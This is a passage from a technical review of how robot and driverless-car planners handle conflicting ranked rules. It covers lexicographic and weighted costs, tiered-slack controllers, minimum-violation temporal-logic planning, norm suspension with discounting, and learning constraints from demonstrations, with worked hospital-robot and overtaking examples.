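| e | stays in lane and makes little progress | (0, 5, 0) | 0 101 00 | 20 |
| d | collides | (1, 4, 0) | 1 100 00 | 48 |

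Ranking the trajectories by these integers gives the same order as comparing their levels lexicographically. A collision adds 32, while the worst possible levels on the other two rules add only $6 \times 4 + 3 = 27$, so no combination of lesser violations can outweigh a collision.

Sorting costs into levels can reverse the strict order of two plans. Trajectory c makes more progress than trajectory a, so a strict comparison of the original costs ranks c higher. But both progress costs lie between 5 and 7, which counts as one level, so the planner compares the trajectories on lane keeping and ranks a higher. A reversal can happen only when two plans share a level on the highest-priority rule where their original costs differ.

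Near-ties remain a problem at the thresholds. If a threshold lies at 3.005, violations of 3.005 and 3.006 fall into different levels, and (3.005, 100) beats (3.006, 2) as before. Wider levels make this rarer, but they also turn larger differences on important rules into ties.

### When large weights reproduce a strict order

The integer is a weighted total, with weights of 32, 4 and 1 in the overtaking example. Such weights reproduce a strict priority order if each rule's weight, multiplied by the smallest possible difference between two of its scores, exceeds the most that all lower-priority rules combined can contribute to the total. The scores must therefore have a smallest possible difference, as whole-number levels do, and the lower-priority scores must have an upper bound.

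When violations are continuous, no finite weight can reproduce strict priority between two rules for every pair of plans, because two plans can differ by an arbitrarily small amount on the first rule. For example, preferring (3.005, 100) to (3.006, 2) requires weighting the first rule more than 98,000 times as heavily as the second, so that a difference of 0.001 outweighs a difference of 98. If the plans differed by only 0.0001 on the first rule and still by 98 on the second, the weight would have to be ten times as large. The failure to reproduce strict priority may be welcome in this case, since with a weight of 1,000 the planner would choose (3.006, 2), as most people would.

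More complicated formulas don't work either. Suppose a function $h$ assigned each pair of violations $(x, y)$ a real number that preserved the pairs' strict lexicographic order. For each $x$, $h(x,0)$ and $h(x,1)$ would be the ends of an interval, and intervals for different values of $x$ would not overlap. We could then choose a different rational number from each interval. But there are uncountably many values of $x$ and only countably many rational numbers, so $h$ cannot exist.

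Finite weights can reproduce a priority order over a fixed, finite list of plans, because there is a smallest nonzero difference between the plans. In the hospital, weights of 100, 10 and 1 give totals of 7 for plan A, 333 for plan B and 42 for plan C, so A is chosen, as it is under the order 1, 2, 3. Halder and colleagues note that equivalent weights also exist for some problems with special structure, such as linear ones.

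### Tests of the integer method

Halder and colleagues measured how far the levels move a plan from the strict optimum, using a point that moves along a line for eight steps. Each step had one rule requiring the point to be below or above a threshold, and earlier steps had higher priority. The problem is simple enough to compute the exact optimum under both methods.

In one scenario with five violation levels per rule, the integer method broke the second rule more than necessary, which let it satisfy the third rule when the strict optimum could not. In the worst case, its violations exceeded the strict minimum by an average of 0.9 per rule, with thresholds spread over costs from 0 to 10. Across 10,000 random scenarios, the average excess fell as the total number of levels rose from 8 to 160. Finer levels therefore approximate the strict order well, but very fine levels also make the planner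 sensitive to near-ties, as the strict order is.

The integer jumps from one value to the next, so solvers that follow gradients cannot minimise it. Halder and colleagues use a solver that draws random control sequences, simulates them, moves towards those that give lower integers and gradually narrows its search. Their changes to an earlier version of this solver reduced the average gap between its result and the best possible integer from 4.13% to 0.26%.

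The driving tests used 12 ranked rules and 1,750 scenarios from CommonRoad, a benchmark for motion planning. The two highest-ranked rules, on physical limits and collisions, were each recorded as a yes or no. The other ten had 31 violation levels each, so the combined integer had 52 bits. The preemptive method found no feasible solution in 51.3% of the scenarios. In the rest, the two methods produced solutions of nearly identical quality, but the preemptive method took 4.9 seconds on average and the integer method took 0.38 seconds.

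The failure rate reflects the implementation as much as the preemptive method. The program used the same random solver at every level and discarded any sample that didn't match the earlier results, so it could easily run out of samples. On the test workstation, the integer method is too slow for live driving because the vehicle replans every 0.2 seconds. The collision rule is also yes-or-no, so braking before an unavoidable crash doesn't count as a smaller violation.

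At one simulated junction, an ambulance approached the car from behind and an impatient driver cut in front. The car moved aside for the ambulance, returned to its lane, braked hard for the other driver and then followed him through the junction.

### Tiered slacks in real time

Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, give up the strict order in exchange for speed. Their controller replans ten times a second, looks three seconds ahead, and solves a single problem with slack variables in four tiers:

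| Tier | Penalty weight | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | $10^8$ | collisions, road boundary |
| Regulatory | $10^5$ | speed limit, traffic lights, route |
| Comfort | $10^2$ | braking, jerk, sideways acceleration |
| Efficiency | 1 | distance from other road users |

Limits on acceleration, steering and maximum speed are hard constraints. The penalties on slack, the amount by which a rule is violated, are quadratic. This made the solver more reliable, but it also means that small violations of even the safety rules are barely penalized. If a safety rule and a regulatory rule conflict so that their violations must add up to one unit, the quadratic penalties give the safety rule about a thousandth of that unit, while a strict priority order would give it none.

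All the rules in a tier share one slack variable at each time step, which keeps the number of slacks down to 120. The penalty therefore depends only on the largest violation in the tier, and the other rules can be broken by up to the same amount without increasing it. Mixed units make this worse, because the collision rule uses squared distance and the road-boundary rule uses plain distance. If a car is 2.9 metres from an obstacle and the required distance is 3, the slack is $9 - 8.41 = 0.59$, so the car can also go 59 centimetres over its road-boundary limit at that time step with no added penalty. Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge the mixed units and suggest dividing each constraint by its threshold.

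They tested the controller in simulation on 150 scenarios built from recorded traffic and scored it on 25 rules. Two of these measure how closely the car follows the recorded human driver, so they penalise any other route, even a safe one. On the 16 safety and regulatory rules, the controller complied 93.6% of the time, compared with 93.7% for a replay of the human driver and between 91% and 92% for two other planners.

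Some rules had worse results than the average. Compliance was 2.9 percentage points below the human replay on staying off non-traversable surfaces, 2.3 on the speed limit and 2.1 on staying on the drivable surface. The two surface rules correspond to the road boundary, which is in the top tier. Compliance on following distance, in the bottom tier, was 2.6 points better than the replay, though a replayed driver cannot react to the simulated traffic. The controller also did not relax its constraints strictly in order of tier. It relaxed the road boundary on 4.9% of steps and the speed limit, one tier below, on only 1.6%.

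Setting all four weights to $10^4$ increased the average shortfall on safety and regulatory rules from 0.04 to 0.91 points, and setting them all to $10^8$ increased it to 1.03. Hajieghrary and colleagues conclude that separation between tiers protects the important rules and that high weights alone do not. The direction of the results supports this conclusion, but the 95% confidence interval for the tiered controller's difference from the replay is −1.07 to +0.52, so an effect of this size is not firmly established.

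Each solve was limited to 90 milliseconds of processor time. The median solve took 28 milliseconds and the longest 104. About 12% hit the limit and returned an unfinished plan. In the worst of these plans, the next position was 15.5 metres from where the chosen controls would take the car. The controller therefore keeps the controls and recalculates the position with its vehicle model. The simulator supplied perfect information about the surroundings. Of the 25 rules, 12 had no term of their own in the controller, including those on stop signs and crosswalks.

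### Scoring planners against a ranking

*ScenicRules* tests planners against a rule ranking they were not designed to follow. Chang and colleagues searched 200 common traffic scenarios and 27 near-accidents for conditions in which two planners would break rules. One planner follows a given path, and the other learned to drive by reinforcement learning. The researchers scored each run with the error value that weights higher-ranked rules much more heavily, rescaled so that 0 means no rules are broken and 1 means every rule is broken.

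In common scenarios without pedestrians or cyclists, the path-following planner broke at least one rule in 76.6% of runs and the learned planner in 96.9%, but their average errors were nearly the same, at 0.127 and 0.134. In near-accidents without pedestrians or cyclists, both broke a rule in more than 96% of runs, but the path-following planner's average error was 0.470 and the learned planner's was 0.252. Ranking the rules therefore shows a difference in severity that can't be seen from the share of runs with a broken rule. The search was designed to find failures, so these rates do not describe ordinary driving.

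### Who decides the ranking

In all of these systems, the designers chose the ranking, and a different choice can change what the car does. In the overtaking example, progress ranks above lane keeping, but in the same paper's list of 12 rules, lane keeping ranks sixth and keeping to the schedule ranks last. If lane keeping outranked progress in the overtaking example, the car would follow trajectory e and wait behind the broken-down vehicle.

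Chang and colleagues describe two real cases in which cars broke lane rules. A Waymo car swerved towards the opposite side of the road to avoid a scooter rider who had fallen in front of it. A Tesla entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, putting passenger comfort above staying on the correct side. Few people would object to the first manoeuvre, but the second is much harder to defend.

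Chang and colleagues studied what people prefer using the Reasonable Crowd dataset by Helou and colleagues, in which people compared pairs of trajectories in 92 driving scenarios. The median annotator agreed with the group's overall preference about 84% of the time. A fixed ranking, with safety-critical rules first and road compliance second, matched the group's preference in 80.9% of comparisons. A random forest, a standard machine-learning model trained on the preferences, matched it in 82.3%.

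Chang and colleagues attribute much of the remaining mismatch to disagreement among people. That is plausible for close votes, but a ranking can still predict the majority's choice when some people dissent. The dataset also records choices between trajectories rather than between rules, so two people who agree on the ranking may still disagree about what distance is too close.

The preferred ranking also depends on the situation. Keeping safety-critical rules first and choosing the best order of the other groups separately for each scenario raised the match to 86%. Some of the gain may come from fitting the particular answers in the dataset, because the four reordered groups allowed 24 possible orders for each scenario.

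In one scenario, several pedestrians walked close to the car. The fixed ranking favoured swerving or changing lanes to keep more distance, but most annotators wanted the car to hold its course. The tuned ranking matched their preference by putting predictable behaviour above extra clearance. Chang and colleagues offer another possible explanation: people don't blame the car when pedestrians cause the lack of clearance. In that case, the ranking could stay as it was, and the clearance rule should count only violations that the car causes.

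The definitions of the rules also affect how well a ranking agrees with people. When Chang and colleagues checked only whether the car's centre, rather than the whole car, was on the correct side of the road, the same ranking produced a different preference in 69 comparisons, and agreement fell from 81% to 79%.

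## Planners that suspend or drop temporal-logic rules

Suppose the hospital robot must not enter the ward until it has disinfected its wheels. This rule concerns the order of two events, so there is no excess speed or missing distance to measure. Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express the rule, but a plan either satisfies an LTL formula or violates it. Minimum-violation planners get a graded score by letting the robot ignore a rule for part of the time and penalizing the plan for that time.

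### From a rule to a graph

LTL uses the same logical symbols as STL but has no time intervals, and its basic statements are simply true or false of a state, such as "the robot is in the ward". With $\mathsf{U}$ for "until", the disinfection rule is

$$(\neg \text{ward} \ \mathsf{U}\ \text{disinfected}) \ \vee\ \mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{ward}$$

Standard algorithms translate such a formula into an automaton, a machine with states that reads a plan one step at a time. This rule needs two states, $q_0$ for "not yet disinfected" and $q_1$ for "disinfected". A step at the disinfection station moves the automaton from $q_0$ to $q_1$, where it stays. State $q_0$ has no transition for a step in the ward, so the automaton rejects any plan that enters the ward before disinfection.

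The planner then combines the automaton with a map, a graph of locations and the moves between them. The combined graph, called the product, has a node $(s, q)$ for every location $s$ and automaton state $q$. An edge leads from $(s,q)$ to $(s',q')$ if the robot can move from $s$ to $s'$ and the automaton goes from $q$ to $q'$ on reading what is true at $s'$. A hospital with 50 locations gives 100 nodes, and the robot can reach the ward only in the $q_1$ copy of the map. Every path from the start to the goal in the product is therefore a compliant plan, and an ordinary graph search finds the shortest one.

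For missions that never end, such as patrolling two rooms, planners often use a Büchi automaton, which accepts an infinite run if the run visits an accepting state infinitely often. They search for a path to an accepting state and a cycle back to it. The robot follows the path once, then repeats the cycle indefinitely.

### Deleting time from a trace

If the disinfection station is out of order, the product contains no path to the ward, so the search fails. *Least-violating control strategy synthesis with safety rules* (2013), another paper with Tůmová as first author, handles this kind of failure for a car in city traffic. Its planner breaks only the lowest-priority rules, for the shortest possible time.

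The measure of violation is how much of the plan one would have to delete for the rest to obey the rule. Let $\tau$ be a plan whose step $i$ lasts $d_i$ seconds, and let $w$ be the weight of rule $\varphi$. The violation is

$$\lambda_\varphi(\tau) = \min_{I} \ \sum_{i \in I} w\,d_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tau \text{ without the steps in } I \text{ satisfies } \varphi$$

Wongpiromsarn and colleagues explain that the original version counted deleted steps, while *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* added up the durations of those steps. The steps are deleted only in the calculation, and the car still drives through them.

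A 30-step plan has over a billion subsets of steps that could be deleted, so trying them all is impractical. The planner instead adds "skip" transitions to the automaton. A skip reads a step, leaves the automaton in its current state and adds a penalty of $w$ times the step's duration, so it has the same effect on the automaton as deleting the step. The automaton can therefore accept a plan that breaks the rule, and the lowest total penalty for doing so is $\lambda_\varphi(\tau)$. In the product, the skips become edges with penalties, and the least-violating plan is a shortest path. If the rules have priorities, each edge has a list of penalties, one per priority level, and the search compares the totals lexicographically.

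In this example, a road has two lanes, each five cells long. A car starts in cell R1 of the right lane and has to reach R5, but a stalled vehicle occupies R3. The car moves one cell forwards or sideways per second. Its first priority is never to enter an occupied cell, and its second is to stay in the right lane. Both rules have weight 1.

| Plan | Cells | Collision | Lane | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
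| Straight on | R1, R2, R3, R4, R5 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Short overtaking | R1, R2, L2, L3, L4, R4, R5 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Long overtaking | R1, L1, L2, L3, L4, L5, R5 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

Each second in the left lane requires skipping the lane rule once, and each second in R3 requires skipping the collision rule once. The search chooses the short overtaking maneuver, with a cost list of (0, 3, 6). Minimizing travel time alone would not make the car return to its lane promptly, because both overtaking maneuvers take six seconds.

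Measuring a violation by how much of the plan must be deleted, like measuring it by duration, ignores how far the car strays over the line. It can also count the wrong part of a plan. Suppose a robot must not enter the ward after visiting an isolation room, but it spends one minute in the isolation room and then 30 minutes in the ward. The shortest deletion that satisfies the rule is the isolation visit, so the violation is measured as one minute, although the robot exposed patients for 30. If the designer records contamination as part of the robot's state and writes the rule as "never in the ward while contaminated", the violation is measured as 30 minutes.

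For rules with memory, it matters which automaton state a skip leads to. The definition printed in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* lets an added transition lead to any state, not just back to the current one. If the robot spent 30 minutes in each room, it could then be penalized for one minute in the ward, return to the state "has not visited the isolation room", and stay in the ward without further penalty. The rules in the paper's experiments have single-state automata, so the choice of definition makes no difference there.

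Wongpiromsarn and colleagues prefer measures of this kind to signed robustness scores. A planner that maximises robustness might drive off the road to gain unneeded clearance from other vehicles. Capping robustness at zero, as Halder and colleagues do, also removes that incentive.

### A reward for each whole formula

In their other 2013 paper, Tůmová and colleagues give each formula a reward, which a plan earns by satisfying the formula completely. The planner maximises

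$$\text{Rew}(\tau) = \sum_{i \,:\, \tau \text{ satisfies } \varphi_i} \text{rew}(\varphi_i)$$

This is the same as minimising a weighted count of broken rules. Rewards that are powers of two give a strict priority order.

The algorithm builds one Büchi automaton with a layer for each formula, which avoids running a separate search for every subset of formulas. A run can pass through a layer to earn that formula's reward, but it must then meet the formula's acceptance condition. It can also bypass the layer and earn nothing. The planner forms the product of this automaton and the map, then looks for the cycle with the highest reward.

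This scheme gives no reward for partly obeying a rule. On the two-lane road, both ways of overtaking lose the whole reward for staying in lane, so they score the same, as would a plan that stayed in the left lane for another hour. Under deletion, each second back in the right lane reduces the penalty.

All-or-nothing rewards make more sense for tasks. In the paper's example, a ground vehicle has to collect three captured units and bring them to base, with two aircraft clearing the way. Each rescue is worth 10 and each vehicle that returns safely is worth 1. There is no reward for partial progress toward a rescue, because a vehicle that gets halfway to a captured unit has achieved nothing. The aircraft cannot clear the way to all three units, so the best plan rescues two of them and sacrifices one aircraft.

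Deletion does not suit tasks, because removing steps from a plan cannot add a missing visit. The deletion-based planners therefore treat reaching the goal as a hard requirement and assume it is feasible. For a task such as "fetch the key, then open the exhibition", a designer may also want to give credit for partial progress. Kasenberg and Scheutz mention 2015 work by Lacerda, Parker and Hawes that scores a partly completed task by how close the automaton is to accepting.

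### Continuous motion

A real car moves through continuous space, so a planner has no ready-made graph to search. The 2014 MIT thesis *Algorithms for minimum-violation planning with formal specifications*, by Reyes Castro, Tůmová and colleagues, uses whole-formula rewards for discrete maps and the violation measure for continuous motion.

The continuous planner, MVRRT*, builds its graph from random samples. It adapts RRT*, an algorithm that grows a tree of trajectories and keeps improving it. Each round has four steps:

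1. Draw a random state, such as a position and a heading.
2. Compute the fastest trajectory to it from each nearby state in the graph, and discard any that touches an obstacle.
3. Add the corresponding product nodes, and connect each to the parent that gives the least violation, with ties going to the shortest travel time.
4. Check whether the new state offers its neighbours a better route, and reconnect them if it does.

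*Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* states that, with probability one, the result converges to a trajectory that reaches the goal with the least violation and, among trajectories tied on violation, has the shortest travel time. The paper only sketches the proof, which covers the best trajectory with a chain of small overlapping balls. With enough samples, every ball contains at least one, and a path through those samples follows the best trajectory closely. The guarantee applies in the limit of infinitely many samples, so it doesn't show how good the plan is after one second.

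In simulation, the car had to pass two obstacles. Under rules against driving on the pavement and driving in the wrong direction, it returned to its own lane between the obstacles, for a violation of 46.4. The experimenters then added a penalty of 10 for each crossing of the dotted centre line. The car now stayed out of its lane until it had passed both obstacles, for a violation of 84.1, compared with 87.4 for the earlier route under the new rules. In another test, the violation in the lowest priority class was 28.3 after 60 seconds of computing and 1.6 after 120. The better plan took a much longer route, because the planner considers travel time only when plans have equal violations.

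A minute of computing is too long for a moving car, so for the golf cart, the program deleted parts of the graph that the cart could no longer reach, concentrated its samples in useful places, and stopped once the violation changed little between rounds. The cart drove at about 10 km/h while the program planned.

### Keeping and suspending norms

These methods assume that the robot knows where each action will lead. Kasenberg and Scheutz extend the skipping idea to Markov decision processes, which model actions with random outcomes. Their vacuum robot has no chance of keeping the rooms clean forever, so maximising expected reward for satisfying whole formulas would not help it.

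At each step, the robot chooses a physical action and also decides, for each norm, whether to keep or suspend it. Keeping a norm advances its automaton as usual. Suspending it leaves the automaton in its current state and costs the norm's weight $w_i$. The violation cost of an infinite run is

$$\text{Viol} = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{suspended at } t} w_i$$

with a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99. The planner looks for a policy under which the automata accept with the highest possible probability, at the lowest expected violation cost. As the run unfolds, the robot also revises which past steps to count as suspended, so bad luck can change its reading of what it has already done.

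The robot has four norms: keep the rooms clean (weight 1), don't interrupt people who are speaking (weight 5), avoid damage to itself (weight 200), and don't let humans come to harm (weight 40,000). With only the cleaning norm, the robot vacuums for as long as its battery allows and then docks, because suspending the norm briefly to recharge incurs a smaller penalty than running out of power and never cleaning again.

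The other scenarios involve conflicts between norms:

| Situation | Cost of main options | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| A puddle would damage the robot but evaporates in three steps | Wait: 2.97; vacuum: 200 | Waits, and cleans the other room if needed |
| Broken glass could injure the human, whom the robot cannot warn | Leave it for one step: at least 5,001; vacuum: 200 | Vacuums the glass and damages itself |
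| Broken glass, but the robot can warn the human, who may be on the phone | Warn and leave it: 103.96; vacuum: 200 | Gives the warning and never removes the glass |

The 5,001 is 1 for the dirty floor plus 40,000 × 0.125, where 0.125 is the probability that the human enters the room at the next step. In the last scenario, the robot needs one step to reach the human, who will still be on the phone with probability 0.8, so the expected cost of interrupting is $5 \times 0.99 \times 0.8 = 3.96$. Leaving the glass on the floor forever costs another $1/(1-0.99) = 100$.

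### Discounting later violations

The robot leaves the glass because of the discount factor. At 0.99, a permanently dirty floor has a total penalty of 100, half the penalty for damage to the robot. At 0.999, the floor's penalty would be 1,000, and the robot would vacuum the glass. The robot's choice changes at about 0.995. Kasenberg and Scheutz introduced the discount to keep infinite sums finite, but it also determines how much a lasting violation matters compared with a single one.

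Discounting also gives distant harm very little weight. Suppose an injury is certain to happen 1,000 steps from now, which is less than 17 minutes if each step lasts a second. Its discounted penalty is $40{,}000 \times 0.99^{1000}$, or about 1.7. The penalty for leaving the floor dirty for the next two steps is 1.99. Given only these two options, the robot would keep the floor clean and accept the injury.

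The discount limits how far minor violations can accumulate. The total penalty for violating a norm cannot exceed 100 times its weight, so even a permanently dirty floor cannot outweigh one immediate instance of damage. Suspending the three lesser norms forever incurs a penalty of 20,600, which is still less than the penalty for one certain, immediate injury. The weights therefore behave partly like a strict priority order. With a discount factor of 0.999, the limit rises to 1,000 times the weight, and dirty floors can outweigh damage.

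Kasenberg and Scheutz call discounting future wrongs debatable and consider two alternatives. Planning only up to a fixed horizon is similarly short-sighted, because it ignores anything beyond the horizon. Minimising the long-run average penalty per step ignores temporary violations. One injury averages zero over infinitely many steps, while a permanently dirty floor averages 1 per step. They suggest a hybrid may work better. For a robot with a known shift length, minimising the undiscounted total penalty over the shift seems preferable to me, provided the planner also penalises any hazard that remains at the end.

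### What the planners cost to run

The product grows quickly with the number of rules. If each rule's automaton has three states, four rules multiply the size of the map by up to 81 and twelve rules by up to 531,441. Kasenberg and Scheutz's method also multiplies the actions, because each norm adds a choice between keeping and suspending it. Four norms turn every physical action into 16 combined actions, and ten turn it into 1,024. Their tests used two rooms and at most four norms.

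For whole-formula rewards, Tůmová and colleagues replace up to $2^n$ searches with one. Most of the separate searches would use smaller automata, so the saving is less than $2^n$-fold. For ten formulas with three logical operators each, the paper's worst-case bounds imply less than a threefold saving, even if none of the automata needs an extra state to read every possible step. If the automata do need extra states, the bounds can be lower for the separate searches. Real automata are often much smaller than these bounds.

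Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a 2021 method that avoids the product by restricting the rules. Each rule must have the form "always $P$", where $P$ concerns only the current state and the next one, and repeating a state must not affect whether a plan obeys the rule. A plan can then break a rule only by being in an unsafe state, which adds a penalty equal to the time spent there, or by making an unsafe transition, which adds a penalty of 1. The planner puts these penalties on the edges of the original map, so the search is no more complex than an ordinary shortest-path search.

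This is enough for many driving rules, including all those enforced in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars in a mock city. It is not enough for the disinfection rule, because whether the robot may enter the ward depends on something it did much earlier. The designer would have to add "disinfected" to the robot's state, which doubles the size of the map, as the two-state automaton did.

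*A\*-based Temporal Logic Path Planning with User Preferences on Relaxed Task Satisfaction* (2025) gives users more control over how a planner relaxes a task. It represents the user's preferences as a weighted automaton, whose product with the task's automaton covers every permitted relaxation. A user could allow some departures from the task and rule out others, whereas a skip transition lets the robot ignore any step for the same penalty per second. The planner uses A\*, a shortest-path search that estimates the remaining path length so that it can examine fewer nodes.

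Automata with clocks can also handle deadlines. *Signal Temporal Logic Motion Planning via Graphs of Convex Sets* (2026) builds these timed automata for simple formulas and joins them, using a union for "or" and a product for "and". A state of the product allows only positions that both automata allow. If two rules require the robot to be in separate places at the same time, no position satisfies both, so this construction would still need something like skips to handle conflicts.

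Kasenberg and Scheutz must give their robot its norms and weights in advance, but they suggest that a robot could learn the formulas from spoken instructions or by watching how others behave.

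## Conflicts among constraints inferred from behaviour

In constraint inference, a robot learns rules by watching people and working out what they avoid. The robot usually starts with a map and the demonstrator's goal, such as reaching a hospital ward quickly. If the demonstrator passes up a route that would have served that goal better, the robot infers that a rule probably forbids that route.

A 2018 method by Chou and co-authors generates trajectories that are better than the demonstrated ones and looks for constraints that would rule them out. Scobee and Sastry trace their reasoning to this method in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Many constraints usually pass the test, so they added a way to rank them.

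### Scoring a possible rule

They assume that people usually choose good routes and occasionally choose worse ones. If $C$ is a set of forbidden states and actions, a trajectory $\xi$ that avoids $C$ has probability

$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}$$

Here $R(\xi)$ is the trajectory's reward, and $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all trajectories that $C$ allows. Trajectories that $C$ forbids have probability zero. Forbidding some trajectories makes the rest more probable, so the most likely constraint set is the one that rules out the most probability without ruling out a demonstration.

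Suppose a hospital porter can reach the ward through the waiting room in one minute, along the main corridor in two, or round the courtyard in three. The reward is minus the time in minutes. With no rules, the porter would take these routes with probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The learner watches three trips, all along the main corridor. The last two columns of the table treat the two possible bans as independent.

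| Forbidden | Probability of the three trips | Posterior if each ban had a prior of 0.5 | Posterior if each ban had a prior of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.015 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Waiting room | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Courtyard | 0.019 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Both | 1 | 0.70 | 0.17 |

Banning the waiting room makes the three trips about 27 times as likely, because it explains why the porter passed up the fastest route. Banning only the courtyard hardly changes their likelihood, but banning both gives the best fit. Scobee and Sastry point out that if the learner may forbid any combination of states and actions, the best fit always forbids everything that no demonstrator did.

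To prevent this, their algorithm adds one constraint at a time and stops when the next one would improve the fit by less than a threshold. It measures fit by KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted trajectories have the same distribution as the observed ones. In the porter example, banning the waiting room lowers the divergence by 1.09, and then banning the courtyard lowers it by another 0.31. Scobee and Sastry used a threshold of 0.1 for their main results, so the learner would ban both. Yet if only the waiting room were forbidden, the porter would still take the corridor three times in a row 39% of the time.

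In tests, one constraint-inference algorithm both missed real constraints and inferred false ones. On a 9-by-9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations, it found most of the constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, a move that hardly anyone heading for the goal would have made anyway. False constraints became more common with fewer demonstrations or a lower threshold. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the fit could be excellent even though many of the constraints were false. When 16 volunteers walked round an obstacle on the floor, the algorithm inferred the obstacle but also three constraints that did not exist.

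*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extended the method to actions with random outcomes. Here a constraint limits the probability of entering a dangerous state, so the learner also estimates how much risk the demonstrator accepts. In a test with 100 simulated demonstrations, the first five constraints it found were real. The sixth was false and lay at the edge of the area the demonstrations covered.

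For continuous environments, the learner can train a neural network to label states and actions as allowed or forbidden. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a training loop that alternates between finding the best policy under the current constraints and forbidding states that this policy visits but the demonstrators don't. The learner's policy and the demonstrators often visit some of the same safe states, which then receive conflicting labels, and the network may classify them as forbidden. The survey also describes a 2024 method by Peng and Billard that first identifies the most reliably forbidden states and trains the network on those.

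### Keeping a posterior

Scobee and Sastry assume that all constraint sets are equally likely beforehand and keep only the most likely one. A Bayesian learner keeps the whole posterior. In the porter example, the probability of the courtyard ban is 0.72 (the sum of the last two rows) with priors of 0.5 and 0.20 with priors of 0.1. A learner that keeps only the best-fitting set would treat the ban as certain. Other researchers have computed posteriors over temporal rules, such as "do this before that".

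*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier Bayesian methods returned only the mean of the posterior, which doesn't reflect how much evidence there is. Suppose the learner wants to know what share of people would judge a manoeuvre safe. A beta distribution with parameters 7 and 3 has the same mean, 0.7, as one with parameters 70 and 30, but the second represents about ten times as much data.

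Subramanian and colleagues use a low quantile of the distribution instead of the mean. At 90% confidence, they take the value that the true share exceeds with probability 0.9, which is about 0.51 for the first distribution and 0.64 for the second. The planner therefore treats a manoeuvre as less safe when there is less evidence about it. They aim for a constraint that is, with the chosen confidence, at least as strict as the true one.

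At a confidence of 70%, fewer than 30% of trajectories violated the true constraint in four of five simulated robot environments. In one of these environments, which simulated a walking robot, raising the confidence from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward. At a fixed confidence of 80%, reward rose as the number of demonstrations grew from 100 to 300, because the learner could relax the constraint it had inferred. The method therefore tends to infer constraints that are too strict, especially when demonstrations are scarce. This lowers the risk of unknowingly breaking a real rule, but it may leave the planner with no compliant plan when options are limited.

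### Existence, boundary and importance

A learner may be uncertain whether a rule exists, where its boundary lies, or how much it matters. Demonstrations provide different evidence about each.

Demonstrators give evidence of a rule when they avoid a route that would otherwise have been better. If the route offers them no advantage, their avoiding it is only weak evidence. Liu and colleagues call the problem ill-posed because different constraints can explain the same demonstrations equally well. In their example, a demonstrator detours around the middle of a grid. A ban on the middle row explains the detour, but adding bans on the top and bottom rows also fits the behaviour. The usual remedy is to prefer the smallest set of constraints that explains the demonstrations. This avoids adding unnecessary rules, but it misses real rules that never affected what the demonstrators did.

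Demonstrations usually limit a constraint's boundary on only one side. If the closest anyone passes a patient is 1.2 metres, the required distance is at most 1.2 metres, but it could be 0.8. Maximum likelihood estimation picks 1.2, because a stricter rule excludes more alternatives and therefore fits better, as long as it doesn't exclude a demonstration. McPherson and colleagues derive the same result for risk limits, where the best fit is the lowest limit that the demonstrations allow.

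A constraint's importance is hard to infer from demonstrators who never violate it. Liu and colleagues give an example with two paths, with rewards of 10 and 9, in which the demonstrator always takes the second. The learner could infer a ban on the first path or a penalty of, say, 1.5 for using it, which would lower its reward to 8.5. If the second path's reward were only 8 in a new environment, a planner with the penalty would take the first path, while a planner with the ban would still take the second. If the second path were blocked, the ban would leave no plan, but the penalty would still allow the first path at a reduced reward.

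### How mistaken rules create a conflict

Scobee and Sastry's method never selects a constraint that rules out a demonstration, so the learned constraints can all be satisfied together in the situation where they were learned. Conflict arises when the start, goal or surroundings change.

Suppose the waiting room really is off limits and the learner has wrongly banned the courtyard as well. A cleaner washes the main corridor, and a real rule forbids driving on wet floors. The robot could still go through the courtyard without breaking a real rule, but the learned rules forbid all three routes. If the planner gives each rule the same weight and breaks ties by travel time, it drives through the waiting room because that route is the fastest, and it breaks a real rule unnecessarily.

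An error in the boundary can have the same effect. Suppose a patient stands against one wall of a corridor 2.2 metres wide and takes up 0.5 metres. A robot 0.6 metres wide can pass with a gap of at most 1.1 metres, which satisfies the true minimum of 0.8 metres but not the learned minimum of 1.2 metres.

Constraint boundaries can also depend on circumstances. Liu and colleagues note that cars merging onto a highway can leave smaller gaps in slow, heavy traffic in good weather than at high speed in bad weather. A learner trained only on fast merges in the rain might treat every gap in slow traffic as too small.

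A planner that tries to be safe by satisfying every rule consistent with the demonstrations may have no feasible plan, because each added rule can only remove plans. If the possible rules include a ban on every state and action that no demonstrator used, the planner can only recombine what people have already done, and any task that needs something new is infeasible.

As the list of possible constraints grows, the chance that any plan satisfies all of them can fall quickly. Suppose there are 100 available plans and each possible constraint excludes any given plan with probability 0.05, independently of the others. The chance that at least one plan survives is over 99.9% with 50 possible constraints, about 45% with 100, and about 0.4% with 200. Real constraints overlap, so the figures would differ, but the chance cannot rise as the list grows. Planners that guard against many possible constraints,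 such as the one by Chou et al., therefore depend heavily on which constraints are on the list.

### Learning from demonstrators who break rules

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it. One emergency trip through a waiting room therefore prevents the algorithm from inferring that porters must stay out, even if they avoid the room on 99 other trips.

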